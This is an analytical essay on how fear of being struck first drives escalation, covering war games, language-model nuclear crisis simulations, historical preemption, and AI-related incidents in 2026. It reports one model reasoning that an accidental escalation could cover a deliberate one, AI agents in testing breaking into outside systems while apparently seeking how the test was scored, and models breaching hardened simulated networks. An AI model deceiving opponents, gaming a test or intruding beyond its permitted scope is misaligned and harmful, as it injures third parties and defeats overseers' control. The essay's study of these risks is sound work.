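No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second, all of which had access to the enemy's network. If the teams were divided evenly among the groups, the 21 and 11 per cent are about six teams and three teams, so the difference may be due to chance. But teams that had only a flaw to fear never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put their forces on alert. No team's plan cited fear of the flaw as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

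Schneider and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a flaw encourages restraint. Some of that restraint has a less reassuring explanation. Players said they held back because they thought their command network might be compromised, or because they didn't expect to be able to launch. Schelling's householder fears being shot but knows his own gun works. A government that was sure it could use its weapons today but feared losing them tomorrow would be under more pressure to strike first than these teams were.

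Teams were much less restrained about the cyberattack. If the attack on the command network counts as the first strike, the results closely resemble those of the button game. Teams thought the attack had few drawbacks and would disarm the enemy, and in the second scenario most of the teams that could make it did so. The most common reason given in surveys was to limit the enemy's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many players also considered the cyberattack less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

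Teams that had access to the enemy's network and knew the enemy had access to theirs were closest to reciprocal fear, since either side could disarm the other. In the first scenario, they were about half as likely to attack the network as teams with a one-sided advantage. In the second, they were slightly more likely to attack it, but the difference was only two or three teams. Several said the flaw in their own network had pressured them to use their access. The threat of retaliation in kind seems to have deterred some of them while the crisis was mild, but to have stopped deterring them once a nuclear attack looked possible.

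Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence for much of the danger. The teams with access had been told that the cyberattack would probably work, so their confidence partly reflected their instructions. Stronger evidence comes from the teams without access, just over 30 per cent of which still included a cyberattack in their second plan, with no information about whether it could succeed. Access also encouraged other kinds of attack. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned a campaign without the cyberattack.

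Fear of the flaw had a different effect, which could be just as dangerous. Some teams let lower-level commanders order a launch, or proposed to automate it, so that the enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by disabling the command network. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had only attacked that network. If its rival had behaved like most of the teams with access, the two could have ended up in a nuclear war that neither cabinet had chosen. This could not happen in the game, because teams had no live opponent and nobody worked out the consequences of their plans.

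The game also assumed an unusually effective cyberattack. Schneider and colleagues chose it as a worst case and thought it unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralised network with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that the structure of the network is what matters. Central hubs make a command system more efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Spreading command over more hubs and connections would make an attacker less sure of success, and such doubt helped hold players back in the 2023 game.

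In a role-playing game about the AI race, players representing governments and technology companies have sometimes launched preventive attacks. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Their account doesn't show how much of this behavior reflects the players' views about AI and how much results from the game being built around a race.

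### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have also given such decisions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

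Payne wanted to see how models behave in a longer crisis, where each can learn from what the other has done. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose their actions at the same time from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

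In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons for limited strikes on military targets. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model (14 games each, counting both sides of the game against itself) | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
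| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini's single all-out attack was deliberate. In Payne's game, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme step that an accident turned into all-out war. These risks added up over many turns, as in Schelling's alternating-turn game, and 86 per cent of Payne's games had at least one accident. Models didn't always try to correct the impression that an accidental escalation was deliberate. In one case Claude wrote that its accident could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation.

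In one scenario, about fear of a first strike, each side read in its prompt that the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Gemini launched its all-out attack in this scenario, on the fourth turn, and gave fear as the reason. It wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats the prompt almost word for word, and that the opponent's repeated warnings were hiding its final preparations. The opponent had also given Gemini some reason for fear by using nuclear weapons and issuing a final warning three turns in a row. But Gemini's attack is poor evidence that such fear would arise without a prompt that presents waiting as fatal.

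Claude received the same warning and didn't accept it at first. It wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. A few turns later it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, which is Schelling's problem. Gemini, its opponent, also de-escalated, which was safe only while Claude held back. Claude then gradually raised the pressure and won.

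GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won three-quarters of the time. The deadlines varied with the scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. But he reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the deadline wasn't enforced, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though, according to the prompt, survival depended on attacking first.

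Fear of being struck first was seldom the reason for GPT-5.2's late attacks. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". In other games, models wrote about their reputation or about an opportunity that wouldn't return. Payne found this preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power, and he counts it as strong support for the theory that shifts in power cause war. The prompt contributed here too, since Claude justified one attack by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

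### Why the people held back and the models did not

The scoring explains some of the models' aggression. On each turn of Payne's game, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no peaceful outcome could count as a success for both models, whereas Schelling's countries both prefer peace to war. The models never chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. Payne calls this puzzling and somewhat alarming, though it is less puzzling given that conceding usually meant losing territory. He suggests that training may also have taught the models not to concede, or that they predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

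The deadline made this worse by preventing retaliation. A strike that won the game or came on the last turn ended it before the victim could respond. Two games ended with a decisive nuclear strike on the final turn. In effect, both sides lost their second-strike capability at a time they knew in advance. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent change of character may be a reasonable response to that.

| | Button game | Cyber war game | Payne's simulation |
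|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One person | A team acting as a cabinet | One language model |
| Choices | Attack or do nothing | Several of 16 actions, in one plan per scenario | One of 30 steps on every turn |
| Opponent | Live | None | Live |
| What counts as success | Keeping the most points, which both can do if neither attacks | Whatever aims the team sets | Gaining territory from the other side |
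| Time limit | None that rewards a late attack | None within the story | 12 to 20 turns in 12 of the 21 games |

Teams in the cyber war game didn't face retaliation either, but they weren't playing for points. Most wanted to return to the situation before the crisis, and many wrote that avoiding nuclear war was one of their aims. They could also combine sanctions, air strikes and special forces in the same plan, while a player in the button game can defend itself only by pressing the button. Teammates could also outvote an aggressive player. One player acting as head of state reported that the rest of the team overruled and "impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

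The number of decisions also matters. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, whereas each human team wrote one plan for the most dangerous scenario. If a team had a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, it would have a 78 per cent chance of using them at least once. This figure is only an illustration, because real teams wouldn't decide afresh each turn. But the difference in the number of decisions means that the gap between 9 per cent of teams and 95 per cent of games greatly exaggerates the difference between people and models.

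The rules can't fully explain how the models played, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the game escalated to threats of a strategic strike and ended after 16 turns. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which may reward cautious answers, but he had no access to the details of its training.

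Payne also looked for an advantage in starting the crisis. The side he designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. He describes this as a modest but consistent advantage, though it is only one more win than an even split. Both sides always moved at the same time, so the result also doesn't measure the value of striking first.

Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions, as Payne acknowledges, and newer versions have since replaced the models he used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on a wider range of decisions, including proliferation and arms control. Changing the rules would help more in studying mutual fear than adding scenarios. The game would need two live opponents who could each disarm the other and who would both do best if neither attacked. The button game meets these conditions, with two people and a few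 points at stake. In the cyber war game, the teams that shared a flaw with their enemy came close to meeting them, but they had no live opponent.

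## What history and recent false alarms show

Players in the button game often struck first out of fear, but governments have rarely gone to war for that reason. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three of the wars between states since 1816 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

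Reiter called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon, whether or not the attacker was right. His count leaves out wars in which fear of being struck first only hastened a decision the government was making for other reasons. It also leaves out crises that ended peacefully, however close the governments came to attacking.

### How often fear starts wars

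Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much larger figure by counting preemptive and preventive wars together. He classed between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 as one or the other, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. Reiter's three wars would make up less than 4 per cent of the same list.

Lindley couldn't separate the two kinds because his data don't record how soon the attacker expected the danger. He counted every war that a power content with the existing order started against one that wanted to change it. This rule misses any dissatisfied power that attacked out of fear, as Germany arguably did in 1914. If both counts are roughly right, most of Lindley's wars were preventive. A Carnegie Council essay also calls preventive wars common, but it relies on attackers' stated reasons, and attackers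 like to describe their wars as defensive.

In the preemptive and preventive wars Lindley studied, the states that attacked first had less than half the power of their targets, which he takes as a sign of desperation. This finding is somewhat at odds with Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, in which a much weaker side has little to gain by attacking first. But Lindley looked only at states that fought, so his figures can't show how many weak states were afraid but did not attack.

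Van Evera gives first-move advantages a larger role than Reiter does. In his 1999 book, also called *Causes of War*, he argues that governments often believe in an advantage that doesn't exist, and that the belief is dangerous even when false. Such a belief also encourages secrecy, which in Fearon's account kept Japan and Russia from a compromise in 1904. Reiter's count would miss a war that secrecy caused, unless fear of an early attack was also the main motive.

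The two scholars disagree more about what the cases mean than about the cases themselves. Van Evera tests his theory on the Chinese-American clash of 1950, the First World War and the war of 1967, the same three wars that Reiter accepted. These wars were chosen because first-move advantages seemed to matter in them, so they can show how the fear works but not how common it is. Van Evera also made a broader check, on Europe after 1815 and ancient China, which Fearon describes as "back-of-the-envelope". He looked at whether war was more frequent when attack was easier than defence, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the value of striking first.

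There is better evidence that governments misjudge their chances. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, Lindley found that states won 73 per cent of the wars they started in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent of those they started after 1945, though most presumably expected to win.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, suggests that preemption seems rare partly because people prefer to forget it. They don't like to admit that dictators were afraid of their neighbours or that democracies planned to attack first. The study's examples include Polish and French thoughts of a preventive war against Hitler, and British talk of "Copenhagening" enemy fleets, a reference to the 1807 attack in which Britain seized the Danish navy to keep it from Napoleon. Several of these ideas were never carried out and others were preventive rather than preemptive,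 so they don't undermine Reiter's count, but they do suggest that governments consider striking first much more often than they do it.

### Would a hidden attack be easier to order?

Reiter argues that the count is low because a government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' help and its own people's support. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the chief of staff asked for permission to bomb them first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that the United States wouldn't help a country that had started the war.

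Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from an online course, gives the simpler explanation, which Fearon also favoured, that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war. Which of these explanations is right matters for cyberattacks. Governments that hold back because surprise gains them little will also hold back from a hidden attack, but those that hold back because they fear blame may be much less restrained if nobody can trace the attack.

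Fearon's bargaining model can show how much this restraint might be worth. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose whoever strikes first also suffers political damage.

| Political cost of striking first | Least that A will accept | Most that B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
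| 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.58 | Some deals are stable |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 | No deal is stable |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No deal is stable |

If secrecy halved the political cost from 0.08 to 0.04, peace would break down although neither side's weapons had improved.

Secrecy would probably protect an attacker from some kinds of blame but not others. A government that loses its command network during a crisis will immediately suspect its opponent and may retaliate without proof. Allies and voters, who impose most of the costs Reiter describes, are more likely to ask for evidence. An attacker that uses a cyberattack to open the way for missiles also reveals itself when it launches them. An attacker that only wanted to stop its enemy from launching, as many players did in the war game by Schneider and colleagues, could stay hidden longer.

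### Israel in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Each side's aircraft were easy to destroy on the ground, so both had a reason to strike first. On 5 June Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours. The Carnegie Council essay on whether any preemptive war was right describes this as the only clear case.

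Even here, Israel had preventive motives. Its army depended on reservists who couldn't stay away from their jobs for long, whereas Egypt could wait. Jordan had worsened Israel's position by signing a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May. Israeli leaders also thought that if they accepted the blockade, their enemies would demand more later. American intelligence expected Israel to win even if its enemies struck first. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop movements didn't prove that it was about to attack. The war still meets Reiter's definition if Israel fought mainly because it feared being attacked soon. But firm evidence that Egypt did not plan to attack would not have reopened the straits or let Israel send its reservists home.

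### Five missiles on a screen

Preemption requires somebody to conclude that an attack is coming, and the evidence for that can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, Stanislav Petrov, was on duty when the warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He had orders to report this to his superiors, but he had a "funny feeling" that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. Rodriguez retells the story in the introduction to a 2025 interview with Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

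Petrov later said he made up his mind in about five minutes. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so the Soviet leaders would have had little more time than he did. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Rodriguez writes that a report from Petrov would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. This is hard to know. His superiors could have waited for their ground radar, which would have found no missiles. But they would have been judging his report soon after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, when Moscow already feared a surprise attack.

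Soviet intelligence had also given Soviet leaders poor reasons to be afraid. Scharre describes VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system that combined signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders to predict an American surprise attack. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in worthless information. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, officials might have compared it with VRYAN's reports and thought that two independent sources agreed.

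Petrov's reasoning depended on the belief that a real first strike has to be enormous. That belief was sensible in 1983, when an attacker would have needed many warheads to destroy the Soviet missile force. But if an attacker could first disable the command network with a cyberattack, a real attack might begin with a handful of missiles. An officer who saw five missiles on a screen would then have less reason to dismiss them.

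Scharre doubts that an AI system could be trusted with such a judgement. Nobody has data on what a nuclear surprise attack looks like, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike those in their training data. If a system estimated the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, its users would have no good way to check the figure. They could ask the system for its reasons, but the answer might not describe how it reached its conclusion. Petrov had no examples of a real attack either, but he had a general idea of why a government would start a war and could use it to reject the machine's warning.

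Scharre also sees ways better technology could prevent surprise. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States watched the preparations and shared what it knew with its allies. The warning helped Ukraine and its supporters prepare but did not prevent the invasion. On the front lines in Ukraine, drones now make it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen.

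### A false report about a Chinese ship

Petrov rejected a false alarm before anyone acted on it. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military discovered the error only when its aircraft were already in the air.

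Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found the mistake and called the operation off.

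CNN's account relies on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original information came from, did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment either, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public, which makes the story hard for outsiders to check.

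The boarding was meant to stop a cargo, and nobody in CNN's account expected a Chinese attack, so it would not have been a preemptive strike. But a Chinese commander who saw armed Americans boarding the ship would not have known that a chatbot was the cause. The incident matters for mutual fear because it shows how a false report can bring a government that wants peace to the point of using force. Schelling's model includes such errors in P, the chance that a country attacks after choosing peace.

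Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, and both countries would then have had to escalate to nuclear war. Perfil finds too little public evidence to say whether even a clash would have followed. A precedent from 1993 is reassuring. The United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the dispute lasted weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. American intelligence had made the mistake without AI, and the two countries settled the dispute without violence.

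Biddle is more convincing when he stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. The analyst was supposed to catch its mistakes but passed one on. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made an unchecked answer look like a document that officers normally trust. Petrov knew which machine his alarm came from and could consider how reliable it was, whereas the officers who received the ship report apparently didn't know that a chatbot had helped to write it. Officials told CNN the military has no single set of rules for verifying such information, and one source said this was not an isolated case. Several experienced intelligence officials also said AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

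### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In the ship incident, people were ready to act on a machine's mistake. In other cases that became public in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computers without orders. Biddle compares the tests in which this happened to launching a guided missile that then veers off course.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have been trying to find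 out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests since April.

*US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece by Cory Alpert, discusses an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government servers in June. The news broke in late September, while Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites during the summer.

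Strategists have long worried about hostile acts that happen without a political decision, and Schelling's P includes them. Alpert writes that the Australian case raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems taking such actions. The act can now come from a private company's software, and the company may not know about it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents, even with its own records to search, whereas Petrov had about five minutes to judge whether a missile warning was real. During that week, the US government could not have given a foreign victim a reliable explanation.

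Network intrusions have already caused confusion in a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers entered several American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the attack to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

The danger of such confusion depends partly on how common innocent intrusions are. Suppose that during a crisis North sees a 20 per cent chance that South is about to attack, and then finds an intruder in its warning network. North thinks the chance of finding an intruder is 50 per cent if South is preparing an attack and 5 per cent if it is not, since the intruder could be a criminal, a third country or a stray AI agent. North should now put the chance of an attack at about 71 per cent, well over the 50 per cent limit in Schelling's main example.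 If innocent intrusions were common enough to raise the 5 per cent figure to 30 per cent, the same discovery would raise North's estimate only to about 29 per cent.

Frequent accidental intrusions by AI agents could make each new intrusion less alarming. They would also make it easier for a government to break in deliberately and blame a runaway agent, an excuse few people would have believed before 2026.

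### Catalytic war

Arthur Lee Burns's idea that a third party might provoke two others into fighting is known as "catalytic war". Cold War strategists worried, for example, that a small nuclear power might explode a bomb in an American harbour, leading the United States to blame the Soviet Union.

The plan can succeed only if the victim finds its rival's guilt plausible, doesn't believe the rival's denial and strikes back before finding the real culprit. A country that fears losing its command network within the hour is much easier to provoke than one whose forces can survive an attack, because the second has time to investigate. Secure second-strike forces therefore protect against catalytic war as well as against a disarming strike.

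In Burns's version, somebody starts the war deliberately. An AI agent could start one without meaning to, for instance by entering a Chinese military network to find the answer to a test question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similarly narrow aim. None of the intrusions described above is known to have pushed two rivals towards war. Australia is an American ally, and Hugging Face is a company with no military.

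Investigators who identify the AI model used in an attack may still not know who launched it. A third country could use a stolen or freely available American model, and Chinese investigators might recognise the model and wrongly blame the United States. This mistake would be more likely because each rival already expects the other to use AI for espionage.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

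Governments have sometimes quickly established who carried out an attack. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Some officials in Washington at first suspected the Soviet Union. Israel soon admitted that its forces had attacked the ship and said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson then used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have taken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention.

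The United States and China have now announced something similar for AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). According to the American account, both sides accepted that name. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation"). The channel has no track record yet, and the next exchange is due by November.

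It could be most useful after an accidental intrusion, if the government responsible can explain itself before the victim responds. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. The claim is more believable if the government hands over the agent's records or shuts the agent down while the other side watches. The government also has to know what happened. Washington can report only what American companies have found and passed on, and in July that would have taken a week.

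The channel would have been harder to use in the case of the Chinese ship, because the Americans preparing to board it believed their information was right. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but an official who believed the report would have worried that asking would give the smugglers time to get away.

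## Whether AI makes cyberattack a first-strike weapon

None of the AI agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 is known to have had a military aim. A government that deliberately broke into a rival's network would have to decide when to use its access, and it might not have long to decide. Access usually depends on a software flaw. The attacker loses access when the owner fixes the flaw or replaces the software, sometimes without knowing that anyone had broken in.

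An attacker is more likely to lose its access in a crisis, because a defender who expects an attack can change passwords, disconnect machines or switch to a backup. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, compare the attacker's position to Japan's in 1941. When war seems inevitable, a country with secret torpedoes that work in a shallow harbour has a strong reason to use them before the enemy finds a defence.

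A short-lived weapon pushes its owner to act early, whether or not the attack would weaken the victim's reply.

### When to use a secret way in

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models how an attacker decides when to use a resource, meaning any way of exploiting a target's computers. A resource's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will occur next. A gain next year is worth only a fraction, w, of the same gain today.

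The best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let f be the chance that they do so in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. The value of the resource, V, is then

V = f(G + wSV) + (1 − f)wPV

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the resource and may keep it, and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

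V = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, as on a die, and w is 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, the best threshold is 3. An attacker who acts on a 3 or higher does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time, which makes the resource worth 3 divided by 0.52, or 5.77. Acting every year makes it worth 5.47, and waiting for a 6 makes it worth 2.94.

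| Persistence (stealth is half of this) | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (always use it) | 3.66 |
| 0.4 | 1 (always use it) | 4.27 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 |

Greater persistence (P) favors waiting for higher stakes, while greater stealth (S) favors earlier use. If P stays at 0.8 and S rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the best threshold for using the resource falls from 3 to 1, because using it is then no riskier than holding it. Waiting also makes more sense when rare events matter much more than ordinary ones. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy in the worked case is to wait for the fourth-lowest instead of the third. Axelrod and Iliev warn governments against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet years, since a rival may be saving its best resources for a crisis.

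Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its stealth was good, since it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could, which was the best choice under the model. The case illustrates the model more than it tests it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's persistence and stealth after the attack.

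Axelrod and Iliev's most useful result for AI is that attackers use their resources sooner when people put more effort into finding software flaws. More searching makes it more likely that somebody else will find the attacker's flaw and tell the target, so persistence falls. Axelrod and Iliev were writing about a growing market in software flaws, but AI systems that search code could have the same effect. In the table, when persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, an attacker who would have waited for stakes of 3 attacks whatever the stakes.

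The target in this model never strikes back or strikes first. Studying mutual fear requires a two-sided model, which Axelrod and Iliev left to later work.

### Why faster access could mean less haste

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 other claims about its character, and asked how AI might change each one. He listed 44 possible effects and concluded that no single answer covers them all. He describes his assessments as preliminary, and they rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

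He argues that an attacker hurries because lost access is hard to replace. If AI could find a new way in whenever the attacker wanted one, losing the old one would matter little. The attacker would also have less need to plant tools in a rival's networks during a crisis, when the rival might find them and take them as preparation for an attack.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. A government in a crisis values peace at 0, a war in which its cyber access works at −40, and a war in which it doesn't at −100. Attacking now would start a war in which the access works, worth −40. If the government waits, there is an even chance that war will come anyway.

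| Chance that access will work if war comes | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −23 | Wait |
| 20% | −44 | Attack now |
| 20%, but AI can replace lost access four times out of five | About −25 | Wait |

Lohn makes a similar argument about surprise. Attackers rely on it because a warned defender can usually stop them. If AI attackers could get past even a warned defender, they would lose nothing by announcing their targets in advance. The defender would believe the threat and might disconnect the threatened system, which could be all the attacker wanted. Attack would then be easier than defence, but attackers would gain little from secrecy. Lohn thinks it is far from clear that AI will give attackers such a large advantage.

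Easy replacement is less reassuring outside a crisis. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, it raises stealth as well as persistence, because the attacker can soon replace whatever it loses by attacking. When both are close to 1, the attacker does best to attack whatever the stakes, rather than wait for an important occasion. Governments might feel less pressure to open a war with a cyberattack but carry out many more small ones. Lohn expects more attacks to raise the risk that one does more damage than intended.

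The pressure to strike early grows if defenders improve faster than attackers can find new access. Lohn describes a future in which AI shortens the time that every flaw stays usable, because defenders discover it, another attacker reveals it or an ordinary update removes it. Attackers would then rush to use the flaws they had found, although better defences would also mean that they rarely succeeded. The transition may be the most dangerous time, because a government that has good access today and expects its rival's networks to be much harder to enter next year would have a preventive motive to attack.

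Lohn's reassurance also holds only if the attacker can still look for new access after a war begins. If a rival's first strike could disable the computers that run a government's AI, that government could count on replacing lost access only by striking first. Finding access faster would then not reduce the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Speed might also remove some of the doubt that restrained players in the war game by Schneider and colleagues. If a single attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent. But each attempt may also alert the defender. If the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of noticing at least one of the ten is 40 per cent.

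### What the 2026 models can do

The newest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

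Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models began on a machine that could reach the network but had no passwords for it, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without further instructions. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single run. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

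OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating three months earlier, on 1 September, and Axios reported that the company would limit access to the model's full capabilities to a small group of testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the rating some outside support, although Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. It reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

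| Date of AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted route | Solved in every completed run |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower: small and undefended, with the attacker already inside | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones: small and undefended, with the attacker already inside | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
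| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | First model to solve it |

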